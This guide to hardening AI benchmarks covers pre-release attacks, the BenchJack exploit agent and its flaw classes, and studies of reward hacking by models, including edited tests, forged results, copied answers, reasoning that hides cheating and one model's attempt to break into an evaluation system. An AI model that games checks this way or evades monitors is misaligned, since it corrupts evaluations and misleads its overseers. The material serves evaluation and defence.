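Evaluators need to report the conditions of each test, because the same benchmark can leak answers in some runs and not others, depending on whether the agent had internet access and what it did online. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify a setting for internet access, so CAISI had to read other evaluators' transcripts to learn that they were running it offline. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 documents about tests in which a model could have picked up answers during the run, and only one fully described the precautions. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed about this item, so the exact count is uncertain, but readers of a published score usually can't tell whether the model could have found the answers.

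## Attacking a benchmark before release

Precautions against leaks cover only the routes a designer has thought of. To find the others, the designer has to attack the finished benchmark before any real solver sees it. The attackers, from cheapest to most expensive, are a solver that does nothing, a solver that acts at random, people who have never seen the task, and an adversary told to score without solving anything. Starting with the cheapest saves money because the designer doesn't have to pay an expert to find simple flaws, such as a scorer that accepts an empty reply.

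### A solver that does nothing

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) advise designers to run an agent that gives empty replies on every task and to treat any score above zero as a fault in the benchmark. This check would have exposed τ-bench's impossible requests before anyone published a score.

Zero isn't always the right score to expect. In *OWE-Bench*, by Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), agents start with a working solution to an engineering problem and try to improve it. The team checked that a missing or invalid submission got the lowest possible score, and that submitting the starting solution unchanged got its expected score.

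Blank and broken submissions often reach parts of the scorer that nobody has tested. Terminal-Bench's scorer passed an attempt if every test result it found was a pass, so it also passed attempts for which it found no results. MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning contests, recorded no score when its scoring code crashed, and later steps did not count a missing score as a failure.

Solvers that give the same reply every time are also worth trying. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, includes some impossible tasks that the agent should report as impossible. A solver that reported every task as impossible passed 30 of the 369. A repair then required at least three other actions before the report, but waiting counted as an action, so a solver that waited first still passed 29. On WebArena, one long reply full of common short answers passed 52 of 812 tasks even after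 a repair, because the scorer only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text.

### A solver that acts at random

Random play may win occasionally without making a task useless, so the designer has to set a limit and test against it. ARC-AGI-3's limit, for example, is 1 random win in 10,000 attempts. If the true chance of a win is p, the chance of seeing no wins in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the designer needs enough runs for this chance to fall to 5% when p is exactly at the limit:

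0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So about 30,000 runs without a win are enough. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 1 in 100 needs about 300 runs.

A single win spoils the result. To allow for one win, a designer needs about 47,000 runs and has to choose that number beforehand, because adding runs after each disappointing result increases the chance of false reassurance.

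The test also rejects many acceptable tasks. If random play wins 1 time in 20,000, which is half the limit, the chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a win is only 22%. If it wins 1 time in 100,000, the chance is 74%. More runs would separate good tasks from bad ones better, though for a small game, calculating the win rate exactly may take less computation.

The random solver needs sensible actions to choose from. If it types random characters at a command line, it will almost never produce a valid command, so we learn nothing about the task from its failure. Choosing at random from a list of valid commands is a fairer test.

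### Test-solving by people

In a puzzle hunt, teams solve a series of linked puzzles, each of which usually has a word or phrase as its answer. Before the event, organisers ask people who didn't write a puzzle to solve it without hints. These test-solvers often find a second reasonable answer or an instruction that made sense only to its author.

A right answer from a test-solver doesn't show that the puzzle works as intended. Somebody who has six letters of a nine-letter word may guess the rest and never reach the step the setter cared about most. The setter should ask test-solvers to write down how they got the answer, including any guesses. After a major change, the setter also needs new test-solvers, because the earlier ones know the answer.

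A small group of test-solvers will miss many shortcuts. If one person in ten would notice a particular shortcut, the chance that five people all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The setter would need 29 people for a 95% chance that at least one finds it. Few setters can recruit that many for each puzzle, and people who enjoy puzzles may not look for a way around them anyway. Telling someone to look for shortcuts is more efficient.

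OWE-Bench used both methods. Three human reviewers had to approve each task, and AI agents attacked every task with instructions to get the highest score without doing the engineering. In some attacks, the agent could read the scorer's source code, which is a useful precaution because the code may not stay secret. OWE-Bench accepted 26 of the about 400 proposed tasks that passed the automated checks.

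### BenchJack's eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, first studied reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, an AI coding agent equipped to attack benchmarks. The examples below come from WebArena, MLE-bench and four other benchmarks: NetArena (network management), FrontierSWE (long programming projects), SkillsBench (short programming tasks) and AgentBench (mixed tasks).

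| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The solver and the scorer work in the same environment | SkillsBench ran its tests on a system that the agent fully controlled |
| Answers shipped with the test | The solver can reach the reference answers | NetArena published 5,000 questions together with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs the solver's text as program code | AgentBench did this with some answers to database questions |
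| Prompt injection | An AI judge can take the solver's reply as instructions | WebArena did not separate the reply from the judge's instructions |
| Weak string matching | The scorer looks only for certain text | WebArena accepted long replies that happened to contain the answer |
| Evaluation logic gap | The scorer checks something easier than the task | MLE-bench did not treat a crash during scoring as a failure |
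| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on results the solver could have written | FrontierSWE read the score from a file that the agent could change |
| Excessive permissions | The solver has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gave one environment control over the computer hosting it |

These classes of flaw overlap, and an attacker can combine them. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they let an attacker do more with any other flaw.

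Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover isolation (six), handling of the solver's output (four), AI judges (five), answer matching (five), scoring logic (three), permissions (five) and adversarial testing (two). Some cover faults that are easy to overlook. For example, a scorer that leaves crashed tasks out of the total raises the average of a solver that crashes often. Another such fault is a checking function that a programmer wrote but forgot to call. To review the scoring code, the designer asks of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?"

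### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

Checking a large benchmark by hand takes a lot of work, and a new version needs a new check. BenchJack does the job in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** It sets up the benchmark, lists the tasks, finds the code that scores them and maps every point where material from the solver reaches the scorer.
2. **Flaw scan.** It searches for all eight classes of flaw and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning programs help to find dangerous commands, but the agent has to judge whether the scoring logic makes sense.
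3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an exploit, meaning an attack that earns a score without solving the tasks. It runs the exploit through the benchmark's official scoring process and keeps revising it to raise the score.

The third stage makes the findings credible because a reader can check a score much more easily than a long list of suspected flaws. BenchJack's rules limit exploits to information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal test.

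The audit found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. Exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. On AgentBench, the attack worked on only one type of task and passed 300 of 903 tasks. The WebArena score is somewhat inflated because, on some tasks, the attacking model also answered in place of the AI judge, which a real contestant normally couldn't do.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how bad a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. A benchmark with twenty faulty tasks out of 500 gives slightly wrong scores, while one flaw in the shared scoring process can make every score meaningless.

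SWE-bench Verified's scorer restores the original tests, but it runs them in the same environment as the submitted code and accepts the reported results without verifying them. Submitted code could therefore change the results without changing the tests. BenchJack used this flaw to pass all 500 tasks.

### Repairing the flaws and attacking again

Wang and colleagues next had a second AI agent repair each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the repaired version. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. The table shows the share of tasks that BenchJack's exploits passed.

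| Benchmark | Before repair | After one repair and a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

A designer who tested only the original exploit after a repair would have thought nearly every benchmark was safe.

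The last four benchmarks were better designed to begin with, and Wang and colleagues put them through three rounds of repair and attack. All four ended with less than 10% of their tasks exploitable, and OSWorld and WebArena reached zero. AgentBench started at 33%, although the paper's abstract describes the four as starting near 100%.

Zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploits. A stronger attacker might find some, and Wang and colleagues used the same coding agent, Claude Code, for attack and repair, so both may have missed the same flaws. Designers who copy the method should also run known correct solutions after every repair, because a scorer that rejects everything would also have zero exploits.

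### Why isolation has to come first

The repairs that failed had mostly tried to protect a scorer inside an environment that the solver controlled. In Terminal-Bench, for example, the repaired scorer put secret random markers around the test output so that it could recognise output from the real test run. But the agent had been able to replace a program that the test run depended on, so forged results appeared between genuine markers. Another check would not have helped much, because it would also have run on software that the agent could replace.

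Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a repair would hold was whether the material the scorer reads came from a process, user account or isolated environment that the agent did not control. Changing the source of that material after release usually means rebuilding how the benchmark runs, and scores from before and after may no longer be comparable.

A scorer that runs outside the agent's environment can still be exploited if it reads results produced inside it. After its repair, SWE-bench Pro interpreted the test logs outside the agent's environment, but submitted code could still influence their contents. The remaining exploits passed 171 tasks, all in Python projects. Isolation also can't hide answers that are available from public data. MLE-bench's repair removed the private answers from the agent's environment, but an attacker could still work them out from the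 public data the designers had used to make the test.

OWE-Bench had this separation from the start. When an agent submits its work, the evaluator freezes the files the task allows the agent to hand in. A separate offline system then tests them with its own copy of the checking code, on cases the agent has never seen.

Wang thinks many benchmark builders skip the design work in which they would make such decisions. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), Wang says traditional software development had explicit stages for system design, but many agent benchmarks "ignore those stages entirely".

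### Whether models take the shortcuts they find

Finding an exploit is not evidence that the models on a leaderboard used it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that models might find some of BenchJack's exploits hard to construct during a real test. Terminal-Bench reports that agents that exploit the benchmark most often get solutions from the internet rather than interfering with the scorer. Designers still have to fix an exploit that no model has used, but users don't have to discard every earlier score because of it.

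Measuring how often models take shortcuts requires a different kind of experiment, such as one in which no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, if the right answer to a calculation was 2, a test might require 3. NIST cites this experiment as showing that more capable models cheat more.

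Each task came in two versions. One changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. An AI model wrote these changes. For the tasks based on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers checked that neither the original correct repair nor an empty submission passed. The final sets had 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The researchers told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

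OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The test conditions made a large difference:

- Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks it cut the rate only from 66% to 54%.
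- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but also lowered scores on the ordinary benchmark.
- Letting the model end the attempt by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

The last result suggests that some of the cheating happened because models had no good way to stop. In the main experiment, a model that reported a faulty test still had to continue for the remaining turns and was repeatedly told that it had failed. These rates are therefore better evidence of what models do when they can't easily stop than of how often they cheat on ordinary tasks.

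### Shortcuts that models could have ignored

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents artificial data to model and asked them to improve a score on a public test set. Each of the three types of task contained a shortcut that the agents were free to use. The shortcut raised the public score but was useless on a second, hidden set.

In one type, the data came from many sources, such as individual users or devices. Each value followed the formula

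value = pattern in the measurements + fixed offset for the source + noise

In the first type of task, an agent could learn the pattern honestly, but it could also estimate each source's offset from that source's average, because the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. The hidden set contained only new sources, whose offsets nobody could know. The second type had near-copies of the test examples in the training data. The third was pure noise, so an agent working honestly could do no better than a coin toss.

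Two AI judges decided whether each final solution depended on a shortcut. On average they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the tasks with repeated sources, 72.5% on those with near-copies and 16.3% on pure noise. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any model, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

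Half of the runs included a warning against leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The warning lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. More than half of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. The other six agents' rates fell by about 3 points on average, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose.

The 54.0% of runs that used the shortcut despite the warning is the better estimate of how often agents disregard what the user wants. Without the warning, agents were told to raise the public score but not that the solution must work for new sources. Averaging a known customer's past values is normal practice if the same customers will return, and the warning removed most of that excuse.

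### Harder tasks and better-protected environments

The rates were much lower in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like technical work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. Thaman modelled the environment on those of common benchmarks and did not plant extra weaknesses. A program searched the record of each run for shortcuts. In one case, o3 was supposed to extract certain entries from a large log but instead copied the answers from a leftover file it found.

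Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, though the two models' training differed in other ways.

Better protection of the environment cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes included stricter checks on submitted files, protection for the scoring files and less access to material the task didn't need. The changes hardly affected honest work, as task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. A designer can therefore remove most of these shortcuts without making the task noticeably harder.

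Making the tasks harder to solve honestly, while leaving the same shortcuts available, raised every model's exploit rate. R1-Zero's rate reached 22.3%, and the rates of the two Claude models that had taken no shortcuts on the easier versions rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is not. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on hard ones.

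Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on tasks that had originally been easier. The two results are compatible. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, extra difficulty made tasks longer to solve honestly but left the shortcut unchanged. ImpossibleBench tasks could not be solved honestly, so a more complicated program mainly made cheating harder.

### Few attempts on OWE-Bench

Cole and colleagues released OWE-Bench in November 2026 and tested 14 newer models on its 26 tasks, with eight trials per task. Agents had between 4 and 18 hours for work such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster. AI reviewers read the records of all 2,912 trials, and people checked every exploit attempt included in the final count. There were attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%.

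Tampering with the scorer never raised a score. One model, Inkling, edited a program that collected the submitted files, but the scorer used its own copy. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the numbers that had generated them, and failed. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%. In seven trials it wrote shortcuts for the example programs it could see, and all seven failed on the hidden ones.

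Eight other attempts earned some reward, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. Six had returned copies of example designs instead of converting new drawings, and two had broken a rule about where a program could keep its working data. The change lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged.

Several differences could explain the contrast with BAITBENCH's 57.1%. OWE-Bench tested newer models, its designers had attacked the tasks beforehand, and an agent could earn partial credit for honest progress. The two studies also used different criteria. Cole and colleagues counted a trial only if the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the work, and they recorded ambiguous cases separately. BAITBENCH counted any final solution that depended on a shortcut in the data.

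OWE-Bench's scores do show something closer to BAITBENCH's shortcuts. Cole and colleagues could compare visible and hidden cases on 21 tasks, where solutions scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases the agents could see. The gap was 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon, which would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the visible cases had counted. Much of the gap may come from honest work that didn't carry over to new conditions, and a designer can't tell how much from the scores. Whatever the cause, keeping the final cases hidden stops it from inflating the result.

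## Reviewing attempts and correcting the scores

Some shortcuts survive every check before release, and designers discover them only from the transcripts of real attempts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators have to examine these transcripts because a pass or fail result doesn't show the actions that led to it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a well-built benchmark wouldn't need this in theory, but they doubt that any designer can foresee every route through a long task.

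### Finding the transcripts worth reading

If 20 models each attempt 500 tasks, they produce 10,000 transcripts, which is too many to read. A small random sample will often miss a rare shortcut. If 1% of attempts use one, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of those attempts (0.99⁵⁰).

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking first at odd attempts, such as when an agent passes in suspiciously few steps or solves hard tasks while failing easy ones. The guide, which draws on work at AISI, CAISI and METR, still recommends reading some transcripts by hand before automating the search.

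Searching attempts for particular words takes little effort but is unreliable. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", they found a few, but other models had refused in different language. Shortcuts are just as hard to find this way. For example, in one attempt that CAISI reviewed, o3 said it would download the published fix for "a lesson".

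### How CAISI reviews transcripts

CAISI had too many old transcripts to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describe the method, which comes down to six steps:

1. Start with an over-sensitive reviewer. CAISI asked models to flag every internet search, for example, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one.
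2. Have people read the flagged passages and mark the false alarms. Use their verdicts to write a narrower list of shortcuts for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
3. Give the reviewer the attempt's original score and the intended solution along with the transcript.
4. Ask three reviewer models to judge each transcript. Each one names any shortcut it finds, cites the relevant messages, rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and notes whether the shortcut led to the pass.
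5. Average the confidence ratings, and count a detection if the average is at least 5.
6. Have people check every apparent success before reporting it.

The first reviewer is deliberately over-sensitive because people can discard false alarms but will never see a case that nobody flagged. Zhong and colleagues similarly told a reviewer for ImpossibleBench to answer "cheating" whenever it was unsure. This helps find possible cheating, but a cheating rate based on the reviewer's unchecked answers would probably be too high.

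Giving reviewers the intended solution made the largest difference on hacking challenges. Designers of these challenges hide flags in all sorts of places, so a reviewer that doesn't know the intended solution can easily mistake it for a shortcut. Reviewers also had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether an attempt had passed.

Averaging the reviewers' ratings reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistakes, but it can also overrule the only reviewer that noticed something. For example, ratings of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3 and don't count as a detection, while ratings of 8, 5 and 2 average 5 and do. CAISI used disagreements like these to find unclear rules. A person should read the cases where one reviewer is very confident and the others are not.

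Dubois and colleagues found that an AI reviewer sometimes carries on with the task in the transcript instead of judging the attempt, or reports something the transcript doesn't contain. Asking the reviewer to cite line numbers reduces invented findings and makes the rest quicker to check.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Checking only the flagged transcripts shows how many flags were wrong, but not how many shortcuts the reviewers missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend also reading some unflagged transcripts, ideally without knowing what the reviewer decided.

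Suppose AI reviewers flag 60 of 1,000 transcripts for shortcuts, and people confirm 45 of them. People then read a random 100 of the 940 unflagged transcripts and find 2 more shortcuts. At that rate, the AI reviewers missed about 19 (940 × 0.02), so they caught about 45 of 64, or 70%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two missed cases. Even if people had found none in the sample, the 95% upper bound would be about 28 missed shortcuts.

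Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that AI reviewers only create another evaluation problem, because somebody has to evaluate them too. They argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right for obvious shortcuts such as downloading a published answer, but it is less convincing for a very long transcript or a subtle fault in the scoring. The only way to find out how well the reviewers did is to have people read a sample of the transcripts.

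### CAISI's rates for 2025

Hamin and Edelman report how often a shortcut led to a pass in CAISI's transcripts:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Writing code that passes the tests without fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashing the server without using the named vulnerability | 4.8% |

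These are lower bounds. People confirmed every success in the table, which removed false alarms but couldn't recover anything the reviewers had overlooked.

The rates also average over models that behaved differently. CAISI's SWE-bench figures come from five models that each attempted 498 tasks, for a total of 2,490 transcripts. The 0.2% rate comes from five passes, all by o4-mini, so the rate was 1.0% for that model and zero for the other four.

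A later audit found far more cheating on hacking challenges. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Kouremetis compares this with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all attempts, including failures. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated passes, so cheating produced a pass in about 15.4% of attempts, which is still roughly 50 times CAISI's rate. The two audits covered different models, and CAISI's included several older ones that may have been less able to find answers online.

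The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. It also shifted the remaining cheating from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A reviewer that looked only for web searches would have overestimated the prompt's effect.

### The UK institute's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI published a study of attempted cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Models had to find a hidden flag in a simulated environment by means such as exploiting a security flaw. Each task had rules and a defined scope, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each attempt and labelled any that went out of scope or broke a rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

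| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 attempts. If the other models had about as many attempts, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 2 percentage points. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't.

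AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Among the OpenAI models, the cheating rate fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then rose again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a weak trend.

AISI adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. Its rates are lower bounds too, and those examples can't show how well the monitor detects unrecognised kinds of cheating.

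When asked, the models didn't reliably acknowledge their attempts or describe them as wrong, and their written reasoning often left the attempts out too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself controls when it writes reasoning. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to see the commands a model ran as well as what it wrote about them.

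AISI's percentages count all attempts to cheat, successful or not, so they don't measure how much cheating raised any score. They also can't be compared directly with CAISI's rates, which count only successful cheating. Before AISI publishes a capability score, its staff read the transcripts to make sure cheating hasn't inflated it. As far as AISI knows, they haven't missed any successful cheating in its published results.

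Failed attempts still matter for security. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. In response, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Evaluators will still need to check whether the models cheat less or hide it better. In June 2026, METR wrote that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection.

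### Three ways to score a shortcut

Once the evaluator has found the shortcuts, it has to decide how they affect the score. If a model passes 110 of 200 attempts and reviewers find that 22 of those passes used a shortcut, 88 legitimate passes remain.

| Treatment of the 22 attempts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 110/200 | 55% |
| Count them as failures | 88/200 | 44% |
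| Drop them | 88/178 | 49.4% |

As estimates of the model's ability, the three scores differ only in what they assume would have happened without the shortcut. If the model would have solved a fraction q of the 22 tasks honestly, its true score is

(88 + 22q)/200

Counting the attempts as passes assumes q is 1, and counting them as failures assumes q is 0. Dropping them assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which makes q 0.494.

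Some people would count these passes however the model achieved them, which makes sense if the shortcut would also work, and be acceptable, in the situation the test imitates. For example, an attacker who wants a server offline may not care how it crashes. But a programmer fixing a new bug can't copy a fix that hasn't been written yet, so counting passes where the model copied the fix overstates how useful it would be.

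Counting shortcuts as failures is a good rule for a leaderboard because it discourages developers from building solvers that look for shortcuts. But it can understate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. When SWE-bench evaluators closed leaks and repeated their tests, models still solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers they had copied. With q at 0.75, the model in the example would score 52.3%. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities should be especially wary of the 44% score, since it may be falsely reassuring.

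Dropping the attempts can be the most misleading of the three options, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. Models often take shortcuts on the tasks they find hardest, so removing those tasks leaves an easier test. In an extreme case, a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and takes a successful shortcut on the other 60. Dropping the shortcuts gives it 40 out of 40, or 100%.

The evaluator also has to say which attempts it is dropping. Suppose that in 18 of the 90 failed attempts in the first example, the model tried a shortcut that didn't work. If the evaluator drops these as well, the score is 88/160, or 55%, the same as if it had dropped no attempts and counted the successful shortcuts as passes. This is one reason Kirgis and colleagues advise counting shortcuts separately among passes and failures before drawing any conclusion. If nearly all the shortcuts are in failed attempts, they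 have barely inflated the original score.

The best solution is to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, which measures q instead of assuming it. The evaluator should include the 18 failures in the rerun, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't spent its time on a shortcut. When a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can report 44% as the main score and publish the counts, so that readers can work out the other two scores.

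### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In the 200-attempt example, the choice moves the score by 11 points. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed the estimated time horizon more than 20-fold, from 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure to over 270 hours if it counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the higher figure is nearly seven working weeks.

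METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a skilled person needs for the task. In simplified form, the curve is

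ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(h/t)

where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose b is 0.5 and a model passes 55% of eight-hour tasks. The formula gives a time horizon of about 10.6 hours. If accepting shortcuts raises the pass rate on those tasks to 90%, the time horizon becomes about 168 hours. A moderate change in the pass rate on long tasks can therefore multiply the estimate many times over, and take it far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

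METR did not consider either of these estimates robust, nor the 71 hours it got by dropping the cheating attempts. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. This evidence led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, so it did not expect the model to fully automate AI research. An evaluator whose test has been compromised can also draw a conclusion from other evidence, and say that the conclusion doesn't come from the test.

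Even a sound time horizon is easy to misread. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that it refers to the amount of human work a model can do, not how long the model can work by itself.

### Removing faulty tasks from the score

Reading transcripts also uncovers faults that make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed attempts by 13 models at τ-bench's airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. They then gave AI reviewers the transcript and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the attempt deserved to pass. People checked every task the AI reviewers flagged.

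They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The benchmark measured how often an agent would pass the same task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% across all the tasks and 40.0% across the 25 without faults, so it must have been only about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

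The 40.0% score comes from a smaller test, and the 25 remaining tasks may happen to be easier. Since Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents usually failed, removing them was also bound to raise the average. The removal is justified because people found a specific fault in each removed task. Dropping tasks only because models failed them would remove the hard part of the test.

Sometimes the fault is in the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with τ-bench had real benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. The evaluators noticed this only after they had finished testing the agent, and they removed its results. Correcting the scores of individual attempts would not have helped, because the agent had seen the examples in every attempt.

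### What to publish with a score

A reader who sees only "55%" can't tell which scoring rule the evaluator used or whether anyone looked for shortcuts. A useful report contains:

- The rules, meaning the exact instructions to the solver and how the evaluator enforced them.
- The solver's access to the internet, tools and files, along with its limits on time and spending.
- The review method, including which models acted as reviewers, what they looked for, how many transcripts people read and how many errors they found.
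- The number of attempts, passes, passes by shortcut and failed shortcuts, and the rule for scoring them.
- The transcripts, with the scorer's input and decision for each attempt.

Transcripts are the most valuable item because they let outsiders apply a different rule. When DebugML found that ForgeCode's agent had used leaked answers on Terminal-Bench, DebugML could replace the affected attempts and calculate a new rank without repeating the whole test.

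Evaluators often have reasons to keep transcripts private, such as protecting secret tasks or a company's confidential information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts, or giving access only to independent evaluators. CAISI advises evaluators that can't share transcripts at all to publish their test settings and review methods. Some records are incomplete from the start, as when AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and had to leave both models out of that part of its analysis.

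An outside evaluator should also disclose what control the developer had over the report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Kirgis and colleagues also want a public register of the known faults in each benchmark, because reports of them are scattered across papers, blogs and social media. They finished their own review of τ-bench before discovering that another team had already found many of the same faults.

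### Patching, replacing or retiring a benchmark

When a review finds a fault in the benchmark itself, the designer can patch the benchmark, release a new version or retire it. A patch is enough if the change can't affect the score of any valid attempt, such as fixing a typo in the documentation, or deleting a leaked answer file after confirming from the transcripts that no solver opened it.

If a change to a benchmark could affect scores, the benchmark needs a new version number. Epoch AI did this when it corrected FrontierMath. The designer should then run some of the old solvers on the new version to find out whether higher scores come from better solvers or an easier test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing the version next to the benchmark's name wherever a score appears. Unless a report says otherwise, readers should assume that a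 result from before the change belongs to the old version.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to consider replacing or retiring a benchmark:

- Scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate solvers.
- Solvers have memorised the answers.
- The mix of answers is unbalanced, so a solver can do well by always giving the common one.
- Too many of the official answers are wrong.
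- The task no longer matters, or is effectively solved.
- The test relies on an assumption that no longer holds.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

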